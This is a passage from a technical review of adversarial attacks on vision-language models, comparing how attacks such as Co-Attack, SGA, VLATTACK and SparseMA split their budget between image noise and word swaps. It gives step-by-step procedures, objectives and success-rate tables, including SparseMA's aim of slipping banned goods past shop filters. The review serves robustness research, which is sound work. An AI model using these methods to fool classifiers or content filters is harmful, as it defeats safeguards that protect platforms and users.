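The formulas above let the attacker spend any fraction of the budget on text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to apply a slope to discrete text anyway. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the model's input entries for an old and a new symbol at the same position, swapping them changes the loss by about

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

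One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible swap, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model on each one.

The first-order estimate is often poor for words. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, point out that it is accurate only nearby, while the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart. In their test on Yelp reviews, where attacks could replace up to 20% of the words, a method that relied on the gradient to choose replacements succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a search that checked the model's actual output. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes errors in gradient-based searches on language models to the same problem.

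Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best set of word replacements is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Choosing one word at a time gets at least 63% of the best possible result if each extra replacement adds less than it would have added earlier, but not every model meets that condition.

A one-word budget avoids most of these difficulties, because an attacker with access to the model can test all the candidates and needs no slope for the text. The attacker must then decide whether to change a word at all. Suppose the joint $d'$ may not exceed 1, and the image attack raises the loss by 3 for each unit of $d'$. A word swap with a $d'$ of 0.8 leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ for the image, so the image's contribution falls from 3 to 1.8. The swap is worthwhile only if it adds more than 1.2 to the loss. A swap with a $d'$ of 0.3 needs to add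 only about 0.14.

Sometimes no acceptable word swap is enough to fool the model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues limited word changes to close matches with the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly. That result is from an early model and involves no images, but Morris and colleagues' stricter limits had a similar effect.

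### Large steps

The approximation also gets worse as the changes grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order effects could dominate for any change that is not infinitesimal, although the first-order effect was larger in their experiments on image classifiers.

Those experiments used changes too small to notice easily, whereas the strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues used much larger ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$ with three modalities, an equal split lets each modality's features move by up to 17% of their size. Reallocation at a temperature of 0.5 could raise that to 39% for a single modality. The slope at the original input may be a poor predictor of the loss that far away. If the damage from the preferred modality levels off after the first few steps, the rest of the budget would do more damage in another modality, even one that looked much less vulnerable at the start.

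## Fixed separate budgets, and attacks that coordinate the two changes

Most joint attacks use a pixel cap and a word cap fixed in advance. They don't test whether more noise and no word swap, or less noise and two swaps, would work better.

Once the caps are set, the attacker still has to choose an image change and a text change that work well together. Early attacks did not coordinate the two. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) paired altered images with separately altered texts. An attacker who knew only the dataset could fool one model on 73% of the inputs it had previously got right and another on 67%. Neither model had stood out as weak when only the image or only the text was changed.

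One explanation is that an intact input can make up for a damaged one. *Iterative Adversarial Attack on Image-guided Story Ending Generation* (2023) proposed this after attacks on models that write the ending of an illustrated story. Changing the text did more damage than changing the image, and changing both did the most.

### Co-Attack, step by step

In their 2022 study of aligned and fused models, Zhang and colleagues built Co-Attack, which coordinates the image and text changes while capping the image change at 2/255 and the text change at one word.

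Co-Attack changes the text first because words are discrete. Searching over words with a complicated objective is hard, whereas gradient steps can easily adapt the pixels to a word that is already in place. Against a fused model such as ALBEF, it works as follows:

1. Use BERT-Attack's method to list ten candidate replacements for a word.
2. Keep the original image and pick the replacement that moves the model's mixed embedding furthest from its starting point.
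3. Fix the altered text and run ten steps of PGD on the image.

Let $E(I, T)$ be the mixed embedding of an image and a text, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which the attack applies to embeddings. The image steps maximise

$$D\big(E(I', T'),\, E(I, T')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E(I', T'),\, E(I, T)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the image change moves the embedding from where the new word had put it. If this term were used alone, the image change could score well by pushing the embedding back towards its original position and undoing the effect of the word. The second term prevents this by rewarding total distance from the original pair.

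The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the total distance counts. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$ and also tried whole numbers from 0 to 5. The attack was stronger with values from 1 to 5 than with 0, and those five values gave similar results. Both caps stay the same whatever the value of $\alpha$, so this weight doesn't divide the budget.

Against CLIP, the attack uses the separate image and text embeddings, $E_I$ and $E_T$, and maximises

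$$D\big(E_I(I'),\, E_I(I)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(E_I(I'),\, E_T(T')\big)$$

This pushes the altered image away from both the original image and the altered caption.

### How much the second change added

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30K and COCO. In the table, an attack succeeds if the model no longer ranks a correct caption first for the image. The fourth column, which isn't from the paper, shows the success rate that would result if the word and the noise each fooled the model independently.

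| Model and dataset | Text only | Image only | Both, if independent | Both, uncoordinated | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 7.7% | 60.0% | 63.1% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 15.0% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 60.5% | 58.8% |
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 19.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, COCO | 24.9% | 41.3% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% |

For ALBEF on Flickr30K, adding a word change to the image attack raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points. If the two changes worked independently, the gain would be 3.1 points, because the word change would succeed on some of the 40% of inputs where the image noise fails. Three of the four uncoordinated results are within three points of the rate expected under independence, so most of the gain from the word change in those cases can be explained without an interaction between the modalities.

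Changing the word adds more when the image attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues also aimed the attacks at a single summary vector instead of ALBEF's whole mixed embedding. On Flickr30K, this lowered the image-only success rate to 20.5% and raised the text-only rate to 13.7%. Changing both image and text succeeded 35.9% of the time, 15.4 points more than changing the image alone. The caps were the same as before, so the relative value of the two changes depends partly on what the attack aims at.

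Coordination helped in three of the four rows, most for CLIP on Flickr30K, where it added nearly ten points. For ALBEF on COCO, it lowered the attack's success rate from 60.54% to 58.84%. It was also slightly worse at keeping correct captions out of the top five and the top ten. When the model had to find the image for a caption, the two methods were nearly equal, at 51.08% and 51.13%.

Changing how the image steps are computed made a bigger difference in that case. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD with a method that uses several rescaled copies of the image, Co-Attack's success rate on COCO rose from 58.84% to 65.90%.

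### When the two changes work against each other

An image change and a text change can do less damage together than one of them alone. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, noise in the image made ALBEF switch its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". Adding a separately chosen word swap made the attack fail.

Some geometry explains how this can happen. Suppose the noise moves the embedding by a distance $a$ and the word moves it by $b$, with an angle $\beta$ between the two directions. If the movements simply add up, the total distance is

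$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\beta}$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the total distance is 3 when the directions agree and about 2.24 when they are at right angles. At 120 degrees it is about 1.73, less than the 2 from the noise alone. In this example, adding the word reduces the distance whenever the angle exceeds about 104 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on a visual entailment dataset. The angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees without coordination, but most were below 90 degrees with Co-Attack.

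Success rates on the same task also show interference. In this test, the attacks aimed at the models' output scores instead of their embeddings:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, PGD | 77.30% | 72.47% |
| Image and text, uncoordinated | 70.57% | 66.46% |
| Image and text, Co-Attack | 79.27% | 76.43% |

On ALBEF, adding an uncoordinated word swap made the attack 6.7 points weaker than changing the image alone. By coordinating the two changes, Co-Attack recovered that loss and gained another 2.0 points. Most of its advantage over the uncoordinated attack therefore came from avoiding interference between the two changes.

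The two changes don't always interfere, even on this task. When the attacks targeted ALBEF's mixed embedding, uncoordinated image and text attacks together succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the image attack alone and 33.2% for the text attack alone. That is still below the 61.4% expected if the two attacks succeeded independently. Interference could explain the shortfall, but so could overlap, since either change alone may be enough to break an image-text pair that the model barely gets right.

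### Conflicting gradients in recommender systems

*Band Together* describes a different conflict, in systems that recommend products using their pictures and descriptions. To promote one product, a seller has to raise its ranking for many users at once, and those users respond to different things.

The attack adds up the gradients from all the users, separately for the image and the text. For one modality, let $g_u$ be the gradient from user $u$ and $G$ the total. The study measures the user's influence on the direction of the change as

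$$c_u = \cos(g_u, G) \cdot \frac{\|g_u\|}{\sum_{u'} \|g_{u'}\|}$$

A user's influence score is high if their gradient is large and points in the same direction as the total. The users who most influenced the image change were mostly not those who most influenced the text change. The two changes were therefore tuned to different groups of users, and the system then combined them into one representation of the product.

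To reduce the mismatch, the attack can add a term that rewards agreement between the image and text gradients, but this helped very little. In one test on baby products, the promoted items initially appeared in the top 50 recommendations of 0.667% of users on average. The ordinary attack raised this share to 4.111%, and the version with aligned gradients raised it to 4.143%. Across all the undefended systems in the study, alignment increased the final share by less than 4% in relative terms.

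An image that appeals to one group of users and a description that appeals to another could complement each other, so targeting different users isn't necessarily a problem for the attacker. In the study, gains were larger when the attack targeted the most influential users for one modality instead of all users. But those users were selected partly for their large gradients, so some of that difference is expected.

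The attacks changed embeddings directly, so the results may not carry over to real pictures and descriptions. Each modality had a separate cap, set as a percentage of the embedding's size. The study used the aligned attack mainly to train a defence.

### Which change goes first

Later attacks kept the two fixed caps but changed the order of the steps. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept Co-Attack's caps of 2/255 for the image and one word for the text, but wanted an attack that transfers to other models. They noticed that a photograph usually has several correct captions, so noise that pushes an image away from one caption may leave it close to another, especially in a model the attacker has never seen.

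This explained about half of Co-Attack's failures when it moved from ALBEF to TCL. Set-level guidance, or SGA, therefore works with about five captions per image:

1. Change one word in each caption to make it a worse match for the original image.
2. Change the image so that it is a poor match for all the altered captions, using copies of the image at five sizes.
3. Return to the caption and choose its word again, this time against the altered image.

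The table shows how often each attack stopped a model from ranking a correct caption first. The attacker had access only to ALBEF. The CLIP model here uses a vision transformer, an image encoder that divides a picture into patches.

| Attack made on ALBEF | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, 2/255 | 52.45% | 3.06% | 8.96% |
| One word only | 11.57% | 12.64% | 29.33% |
| Both, uncoordinated | 65.69% | 17.60% | 31.17% |
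| Co-Attack | 77.16% | 15.21% | 23.60% |
| SGA | 97.24% | 45.42% | 33.38% |

On ALBEF itself, the image change accounts for most of the attack's success. On CLIP, changing one word succeeds more than three times as often as adding image noise, and doing both raises the success rate by less than two points over changing the word alone. Co-Attack does worse on CLIP than changing the word alone. It tunes both its image steps and its choice of word to ALBEF's embedding, which may explain why it transfers badly.

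Lu and colleagues say that attacking both modalities is consistently better than attacking one. Their results mostly support this, with exceptions. When ALBEF was the surrogate and the target was a version of CLIP with a different image encoder, changing one word of the caption made the model retrieve the wrong image 46.11% of the time. The uncoordinated joint attack succeeded 45.49% of the time, and even SGA reached only 46.57%.

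Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoGA*, reversed Co-Attack's order. They alter the image first, under a cap of 8/255, and then search for words with the finished image as a guide. The search ranks words by how much hiding each one changes the text's relation to the original text and to the altered image. It then collects at least ten altered texts and chooses the one with the highest score:

$$\beta\, D\big(E_T(T'),\, E_I(I')\big) - (1 - \beta)\, D\big(E_T(T'),\, E_T(T)\big)$$

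The first part rewards a mismatch with the altered image, and the second penalises a large shift in the text's own embedding. Wu and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the angle above) to 0.7. They found that choosing the word using the altered image worked better than using the original. A discrete search can therefore use information from the other modality, as long as that modality is already fixed.

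CoGA's text budget can exceed one word. If one-word changes yield fewer than ten candidates, the search moves on to two words, then three, until it has ten. This makes its results hard to compare with those of one-word attacks.

The order may matter less than the task. In visual question answering, Wu and colleagues found that the text-only BERT-Attack succeeded against ALBEF 60.26% of the time, compared with 46.50% for Co-Attack, 41.30% for PGD on the image, and 66.86% for CoGA. They point out that a question's exact wording largely determines its answer, so a small change to the text can do a lot of damage.

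### The convention in 2026

SADCA, a 2026 attack by Li, Xu and colleagues, alternates between text and image instead of choosing an order. It allows an image perturbation of 8/255 and one changed word. In each of five rounds, it updates the captions and then takes ten steps on the image. Each update uses the latest version of the other modality, so the direction of the attack keeps changing.

Earlier attacks only pushed an image away from its correct captions. SADCA also pulls the image towards 20 randomly chosen captions of other photographs, and pulls the text towards unrelated images in the same way.

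With ALBEF as the surrogate, SADCA succeeded 81.10% of the time in stopping CLIP from ranking a correct caption first, compared with 36.69% for SGA under the same caps. When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the alternating updates with a fixed interaction for the same number of steps, the attack became weaker, so the extra computation doesn't account for the whole improvement.

Better image steps account for a good part of SADCA's advantage over SGA. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave SGA 50 image steps instead of 10 and added random transformations of the image, its average success rate on the three unseen models rose from 54.72% to 67.99% without a larger budget. SADCA averaged 88.35%, also without a larger budget.

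Other attacks from 2026 keep the same convention. *Transform to Transfer* allows a pixel change of 8/255 and one changed word, and raises the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP to 92.27%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* also caps the pixel change and replaces a small number of tokens (words or parts of words). VLATTACK, an earlier attack by Yin and colleagues, is an exception because it may change just one modality.

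The pixel cap is four times Co-Attack's while the word cap is still one, so the budget has shifted towards the image, though none of these attacks was designed to find the best split.

### Removing one change from a universal attack

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) provides the most useful measurements of each modality's contribution. Its universal attack, HRA, adds the same noise pattern, capped at 12/255, to every image and replaces one word in each caption with a word from a fixed list.

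HRA finds the noise by combining the current gradient with the previous one and an estimate of the gradients a few steps ahead, which keeps the noise from fitting one model too closely. It builds the word list by hiding each word in the training captions and keeping those whose absence changes the embedding most. It then inserts these words into other captions and ranks them by the damage they do.

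Zhang, Bai and Huang removed either the word or the image noise and left the rest of the attack the same. They developed the attack on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The first table shows how often other models failed to find a correct caption for an image, and the second shows how often they failed to find the image for a caption.

| Target, finding captions | Word only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
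| CLIP ResNet50 | 40.49% | 67.43% | 76.63% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.47% | 28.34% | 54.97% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.02% | 36.81% | 61.84% |
| ALBEF | 22.73% | 20.33% | 40.98% |
| TCL | 35.30% | 24.34% | 52.37% |

| Target, finding images | Word only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 74.37% | 76.35% | 88.54% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.84% | 45.72% | 79.35% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.56% | 66.33% | 85.73% |
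| ALBEF | 57.95% | 21.23% | 70.28% |
| TCL | 69.12% | 24.38% | 76.95% |

Used alone, image noise does more damage than the word change to ResNet50 and ViT-L/14, but less to ViT-B/32, ALBEF and TCL. The size of the gap also depends on the task. On ALBEF, the word change leads by about 2 points for finding captions and 37 for finding images. On ResNet50, noise leads by 27 points for finding captions and 2 for finding images. An attacker who didn't know the target model would often choose the weaker change, which is a practical reason to use both.

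Changing the word probably has more effect in the second task because the altered caption is the search query. The model also has fewer chances to find a correct match in that task, since each caption has only one correct photograph, while each photograph has about five correct captions.

The image and text changes show little sign of interfering with each other here. For finding captions, every joint rate in the table is within five points of the rate expected if the two changes acted independently. On ALBEF, for instance, the expected rate is 38.4% and the attack reached 41.0%.

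HRA's success also depends on which word it replaces, even though the cap counts any choice as one word. On ALBEF, replacing a random word instead of the most important one lowered the joint success rate from 40.98% to 32.22% for caption retrieval and from 70.28% to 57.65% for image retrieval.

Zhang, Bai and Huang also plotted success against the size of each change. Success generally rose as either the image noise or the text budget increased, though they warn that large changes are easier to detect. One set of curves varies the image budget and the other varies the text budget, so the curves don't show how much extra noise would make up for leaving the text unchanged. Measuring that tradeoff would require testing many combinations of the two budgets and measuring how noticeable each combination is.

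### Is it fair to compare joint and single attacks?

The best possible joint attack with full image and text budgets is at least as strong as the best image-only attack under the same pixel cap, because it can leave the text unchanged. When a joint attack does worse, as the uncoordinated one did on visual entailment, the cause is how it chose the changes.

A finding that joint attacks beat single-modality attacks therefore shows that the second change helps when it doesn't reduce the budget for the first. The comparison is reasonable if separate programs check the image and the text, but unfair if one person looks at both.

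For a fair comparison in that case, the image-only attack should get a higher pixel cap. Zhao and colleagues' study of image noise implies a $d'$ of 0.88 at 8/255, or about 0.22 at 2/255 if $d'$ grows in proportion to the cap. Suppose one replaced word has a $d'$ of 0.5, a value that no study of captions has measured. If the two changes are treated as independent clues, the joint attack has a $d'$ of 0.55. An equally noticeable image-only attack could use about 5/255, two and a half times Co-Attack's cap.

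Raising the cap on image noise can make an attack much more successful. Lu and colleagues tested image-only PGD at 2/255, and Li, Xu and colleagues tested it at 8/255. Both used ALBEF as the surrogate and reported identical results for the one-word attack, so their figures give a rough idea of how much the attacker gains from adding more noise and from changing a word. The table gives the attack success rates for caption retrieval.

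| Target | Image only, 2/255 | Image only, 8/255 | Image at 2/255 plus one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 52.45% | 93.74% | 65.69% |
| TCL | 3.06% | 24.03% | 17.60% |
| CLIP | 8.96% | 10.67% | 31.17% |

Quadrupling the noise raised the success rate more than adding a word did against ALBEF and TCL. Against CLIP, the extra noise barely helped, while adding a word more than tripled the success rate. Adding a word therefore seems most valuable when the target differs greatly from the surrogate, because noise made for one model may have little effect on another, while a new word is meaningful input to every model.

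The comparison has weaknesses. Noise at 8/255 may be more noticeable than noise at 2/255 plus a one-word change, and the two papers' versions of PGD may differ in more than the cap. When CLIP was its own surrogate, the success rate was 70.92% at 2/255 and 69.33% at 8/255, though a higher cap should not make the attack weaker. Newer image attacks also transfer much better than plain PGD, so noise might now be about as effective as the word change, even against CLIP.

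Attacks that change only the image or only the text often get a weaker search method as well as a smaller budget. Co-Attack reached 70.6% on ALBEF, compared with 60.0% for changing the image alone. But when Zhang and colleagues ran an image-only attack with the method that uses rescaled copies, it reached 70.2%, which removes nearly all of Co-Attack's lead. Giving Co-Attack the same improvement raised it to 72.2%.

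Comparisons between universal attacks have a similar problem. HRA's success rate against caption retrieval on ALBEF was 40.98%, compared with 13.14% for ETU, an earlier attack that changes only the image. Without its word swap, HRA's rate fell to 20.33%, which removed almost three quarters of its lead over ETU.

The word change may also be credited with successes that shouldn't count, because it can make the caption false, whereas an image-only attack leaves the caption unchanged. In examples from *Transform to Transfer*, one swap turns a woman's pink dress turquoise and another turns a baseball catcher into a pitcher, so the captions no longer describe their photographs. HRA's most effective version replaces the most important word in a caption with one from a fixed list, which seems even more likely to make the caption false.

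A fair test would raise the image-only attack's perturbation cap until people noticed its changes as often as they noticed the joint attack's, give both attacks the same search effort, and count only word swaps that leave the caption true. None of the comparisons above meets all three conditions.

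## Attacks that decide the split for each input

An attack with fixed caps usually changes both the image and the text of every input, even when changing only one would have fooled the model. Two attacks from 2023 choose what to change for each input. VLATTACK tries the image alone, then the text alone, and changes both only if neither works. SparseMA divides the image into patches, ranks the patches and words in a single list, and changes them in that order until the model fails.

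### VLATTACK, step by step

Yin and colleagues designed VLATTACK for an attacker who has a public pre-trained model and wants to fool a version that someone else has trained further for a particular task. The attacker can query the target but can't see its parameters. For each input, the attack works as follows:

1. Run 20 steps of PGD on the image, using the public model. Send the altered image to the target with the original text, and stop if the answer is wrong.
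2. If it isn't, go back to the original image. Use BERT-Attack to list texts with one changed word, and keep those whose similarity to the original text is above 0.95. Send each to the target with the original image, and stop if one works.
3. If none works, rank the failed texts by similarity to the original. Pair each in turn with the altered image, take more image steps for each text, and stop at the first success.

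The image steps don't use the target's answer. They change how the public model represents the image at every layer, in the hope that the target still processes images in much the same way. With $a_i$ for the features in the image encoder and $b_k$ for the image's features in the part of the model that combines image and text, the steps minimise

$$\sum_i \cos\big(a_i(I),\, a_i(I')\big) + \sum_k \cos\big(b_k(I, T),\, b_k(I', T)\big)$$

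In the third stage, the altered text replaces $T$ alongside the altered image, so the new noise adapts to the new word, as in Co-Attack.

### Dividing 40 image steps

VLATTACK allows 40 image steps in total. The first stage uses 20, and the texts in the third stage share the rest equally. If the second stage leaves $n$ texts, the third stage tries the best $K$ of them and gives each $N_k$ steps, where

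$$K = \min(n,\, 20) \qquad \text{and} \qquad N_k = \left\lfloor \frac{20}{K} \right\rfloor$$

In Yin and colleagues' example, a question about what a table is made of, each text gets six steps, which implies three texts. Rounding can leave steps unused. With eleven texts, each gets one step, and nine of the 20 remaining steps go unused. If no text passes the similarity check, all 20 go to the image, and the attack becomes image-only.

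Yin and colleagues also tried first stages of 5 to 40 steps, keeping the total at 40. The success rate was highest with a 5-step first stage and fell steadily as that stage grew. A short first stage leaves more inputs for the later stages and lets the third stage try more texts, up to 35 instead of 20, while a 40-step first stage leaves no steps for a third stage.

They chose 20 anyway, because a shorter first stage also leaves more of the final inputs with altered text. They call 20 the best trade-off between success and naturalness. This assumes that altered text looks less natural than an altered image, but they didn't test this assumption on people.

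The split of steps determines how much search effort goes to the image and how much to the text, but it has little to do with how large the changes are. Each step moves a colour value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a value can reach the cap of 16/255 in seven steps. The attack finishes all 20 steps before trying the image on the target, so the noise may reach 16/255 even when 2/255 would have been enough.

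A successful VLATTACK attack thus uses image noise within the full cap, one changed word, or both. The method can avoid an unnecessary change, but it doesn't search for the smallest change that works.

### How often one change was enough

The table gives attack success rates on three models. In visual reasoning, the model decides whether a sentence matches the images. The fourth column, which isn't from the paper, is the share of inputs that at least one of the two single attacks would break if their successes were statistically independent.

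| Model and task | Image only | Text only | Either, if independent | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, question answering | 65.20% | 17.24% | 71.2% | 78.05% |
| ViLT, visual reasoning | 52.17% | 32.18% | 67.6% | 66.65% |
| BLIP, question answering | 25.04% | 21.04% | 40.8% | 48.78% |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.16% | 33.08% | 51.3% | 52.66% |
| OFA, question answering | 54.05% | 10.22% | 58.7% | 78.82% |
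| OFA, visual entailment | 29.19% | 10.51% | 36.6% | 41.78% |

On ViLT question answering, most successful attacks probably needed only one change. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that a model with a strong preference for a vulnerable modality can be fooled through that modality alone.

OFA question answering is a clear exception. Even if the image attack and the text attack never succeeded on the same input, together they would break only 64.3% of inputs. VLATTACK broke 78.82%, so for at least 14.5% of all inputs, it succeeded where neither attack worked alone.

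If the image-only and text-only attacks succeed independently, trying one and then the other could explain nearly all of VLATTACK's success on visual reasoning. But some inputs are probably easy to break either way. If so, the two attacks succeed on the same inputs more often than independence implies, and the third stage contributed more than the table suggests.

An ablation by Yin and colleagues supports including the third stage. They compared VLATTACK with a version that paired the altered image with each altered text but took no further image steps. That version beat the first two stages alone, and the full attack beat both. Adding text still helped when they replaced PGD with two other optimisers, with VLATTACK beating the image-only attack by an average of 9.7 and 9.3 points.

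### Why the image goes first

Yin and colleagues attack the image first because pixels can change continuously, which makes gradients easy to use. Their results mostly support this order, but on BLIP visual reasoning the text attack succeeded more often than the image attack (33.08% versus 27.16%). VLATTACK has no step that detects such cases and attacks the text first.

The order in which the attack tries image and text matters for inputs where either change alone would fool the model. If the image and text attacks on BLIP visual reasoning succeeded independently of each other, these would make up about 9% of all inputs. Trying the image first adds noise to all of them and keeps their original words, while trying the text first would change one word and leave the image clean. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, so the published split for these inputs depends only on the order.

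A stealthy attacker would begin with whichever change people are less likely to notice, which may not be the change to the image. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, viewers flagged 42% of images with noise at 16/255, VLATTACK's cap for most tasks.

Yin and colleagues' crowd study doesn't settle the matter, because workers judged the model's answers and never saw the altered inputs. It does raise a different problem, which is that VLATTACK's success rate may include changed answers that people still accept. Workers called 307 of the 650 answers "definitely correct". If the sample was drawn from all inputs, the success rate of 78.05% implies that only about 143 answers were unchanged, so roughly 160 of the answers workers accepted had changed.

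This can happen because the study counts only the answer that human annotators favoured most as correct for each question. An attack that moves the model from one reasonable answer to another therefore counts as a success. VLATTACK stops at the first success, so this also ends the search and fixes the split for that input.

### SparseMA: patches and words in one list

SparseMA does not require choosing an order in advance. Yu and colleagues wanted to imitate sellers who get banned goods past a shop's filters by smearing parts of a photograph and rewording the title. These changes are large, visible and confined to a few places, unlike faint noise spread over a whole image.

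Treating the image as a set of patches makes it discrete, like text. The attacker needs the target's output scores but no gradients. SparseMA works as follows:

1. Cut the image into square patches, 20 pixels on a side in the main tests, and split the text into words.
2. Black out each patch in turn, or replace each word with a marker for an unknown word, and record how far the score for the correct label falls.
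3. Divide each fall by the size of the change, and sort all the patches and words by the result.
4. Go down the list. Replace each patch with a black, white or crossed black-and-white square, and each word with one of its four nearest synonyms, choosing whichever lowers the score most. Stop when the model gives a wrong label.
5. Pick a changed patch or word at random and restore the original. Keep the restoration if the model is still wrong, and repeat.

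For an element $e$, which may be a patch or a word, the score in step 3 is

$$\text{importance}(e) = \frac{f(y \mid I, T) - f(y \mid I_e, T_e)}{d_e}$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$, $(I_e, T_e)$ is the input with that element blanked out, and $d_e$ is the size of the change. This is damage per unit of change, the same ratio that decides the best split under a summed budget. But SparseMA has no fixed total to spend. It keeps going until the attack succeeds or the list runs out.

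Step 5 matters because the ranking comes from blanking each element on its own, and some changes may no longer be necessary once several elements have changed together. Yu and colleagues make four attempts for every changed element, which leaves less than a 2% chance of never trying a particular one. Varying the number of attempts per element from two to eight had almost no effect. The share of changed pixels stayed between 8.71% and 8.78%, and the share of changed words between 6.73% and 6.92%.

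The restoration step doesn't account for which changes are more noticeable. If it can restore either a patch or a word but not both, which one stays altered depends on chance.

SparseMA's single list worked better than two separate attacks. Yu and colleagues compared SparseMA with a combination of Sparse-RS, which changes a limited number of pixels, and PWWS, which swaps words for synonyms. SparseMA succeeded more often in seven of nine tests and nearly as often in the other two. It also needed far fewer queries, for example 388 instead of 969 per input on one CLIP model.

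### The missing exchange rate

SparseMA's ranking depends on $d_e$, which determines how large a patch is considered to be relative to a word. Yu and colleagues call it the "perturbation size" but give no formula for it.

Suppose blacking out a patch lowers the correct label's score by 0.04 and removing a word lowers it by 0.10. The image is 224 pixels on a side and the text has 14 words, the average in two of the datasets. The ranking could go either way:

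| How $d_e$ measures size | Patch | Word | Higher in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each element counts as 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Word |
| Share of the image or text changed | 5.0 | 1.4 | Patch |

Under the second measure, the patch covers 0.8% of the image, while the word is 7.1% of the text. In a 100-word text, one word would be 1% and its importance would rise to 10, putting it ahead of the patch again. The length of a caption can therefore determine which modality the attack changes, even if the model's reliance on each word stays the same.

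Neither measure is clearly the right one. Counting changed elements treats a black square in the image and a synonym in the text as equally large changes, while measuring the share changed treats 1% of the pixels as equal to 1% of the words.

### Which modality SparseMA changed

Yu and colleagues tested SparseMA on models that classify the sentiment of social media posts (MVSA) or sort tweets about disasters (CrisisMMD). For each successful attack, they recorded whether the final input had changes to the image, the text or both. The table lists those shares alongside the success rates of Sparse-RS, which changes only the image, and PWWS, which changes only the text. The CLIP model is the one with a vision transformer.

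| Model and data | Sparse-RS succeeds | PWWS succeeds | SparseMA succeeds | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MVSA-Single | 80.8% | 24.7% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 3.6% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, CrisisMMD | 12.9% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 68.9% |
| ALBEF, MVSA-Single | 50.4% | 39.2% | 61.7% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 44.4% |
| ALBEF, MVSA-Multi | 22.1% | 22.3% | 40.7% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 56.3% |
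| ALBEF, CrisisMMD | 30.4% | 34.4% | 56.3% | 12.0% | 33.9% | 54.2% |

The last three columns describe successful attacks only. For CLIP on disaster tweets, they cover about a quarter of the inputs.

No single split would suit all five rows, because the share of SparseMA's successes that left the text unchanged varied with both the model and the task. On the same sentiment posts, that share was 60.0% against CLIP but only 27.0% against ALBEF. On disaster tweets, it was 15.0% against CLIP.

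Yu and colleagues conclude that SparseMA finds the more vulnerable modality and suggest using it to measure vulnerability. The first row fits this conclusion well, since the image attack was far stronger than the text attack. The last row fits less well, because the separate image and text attacks on ALBEF were about equally successful on disaster tweets, yet SparseMA changed only the text nearly three times as often as only the image.

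The "both" column is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues say that SparseMA tends to change both modalities when the model resists changes to each one. This may simply be because the attack has to go further down the list to fool a resistant model, and a longer stretch of the list is more likely to contain both patches and words.

### Larger patches move the split towards text

In one test, Yu and colleagues kept the CLIP model and the sentiment posts the same and varied only the size of the patches.

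| Patch side in pixels | Success rate | Image only | Text only | Both | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.7% | 70.0% | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1,642 |
| 12 | 83.8% | 66.0% | 1.4% | 32.9% | 811 |
| 16 | 76.3% | 57.0% | 3.9% | 39.6% | 510 |
| 20 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 3.6% | 36.0% | 366 |
| 24 | 77.3% | 57.0% | 5.4% | 37.9% | 273 |
| 28 | 78.8% | 56.0% | 5.0% | 39.1% | 188 |
| 32 | 75.4% | 51.0% | 6.4% | 42.6% | 159 |

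SparseMA changed words in about 30% of its successes with the smallest patches and 49% with the largest, although the trend wasn't perfectly smooth. The model and the posts stayed the same, so these shares partly reflect patch size and not only the model's vulnerability.

The trend has at least two possible causes. A large patch usually covers some pixels that the model doesn't need, so if $d_e$ grows with the patch's area, the damage per unit of change falls and words move up the list. The number of patches also matters. A 224×224 image contains 784 patches of side 8 but only 49 of side 32, while the number of words stays the same. With hundreds of small patches, the attack is more likely to succeed before it reaches a word.

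Yu and colleagues chose patches with a side of 20 for their main tests to balance success against the number of queries. The 60.0% share of attacks that changed only the image thus depends partly on how many queries they were willing to make. An attacker who allowed more queries would use smaller patches and leave the text unchanged more often.

### Visible patches and odd words

SparseMA defines stealth as preserving the post's meaning, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that try to hide their noise. A black square on a photograph may not look suspicious where people often crop, cover or annotate images, but anyone looking for tampering will see it at once.

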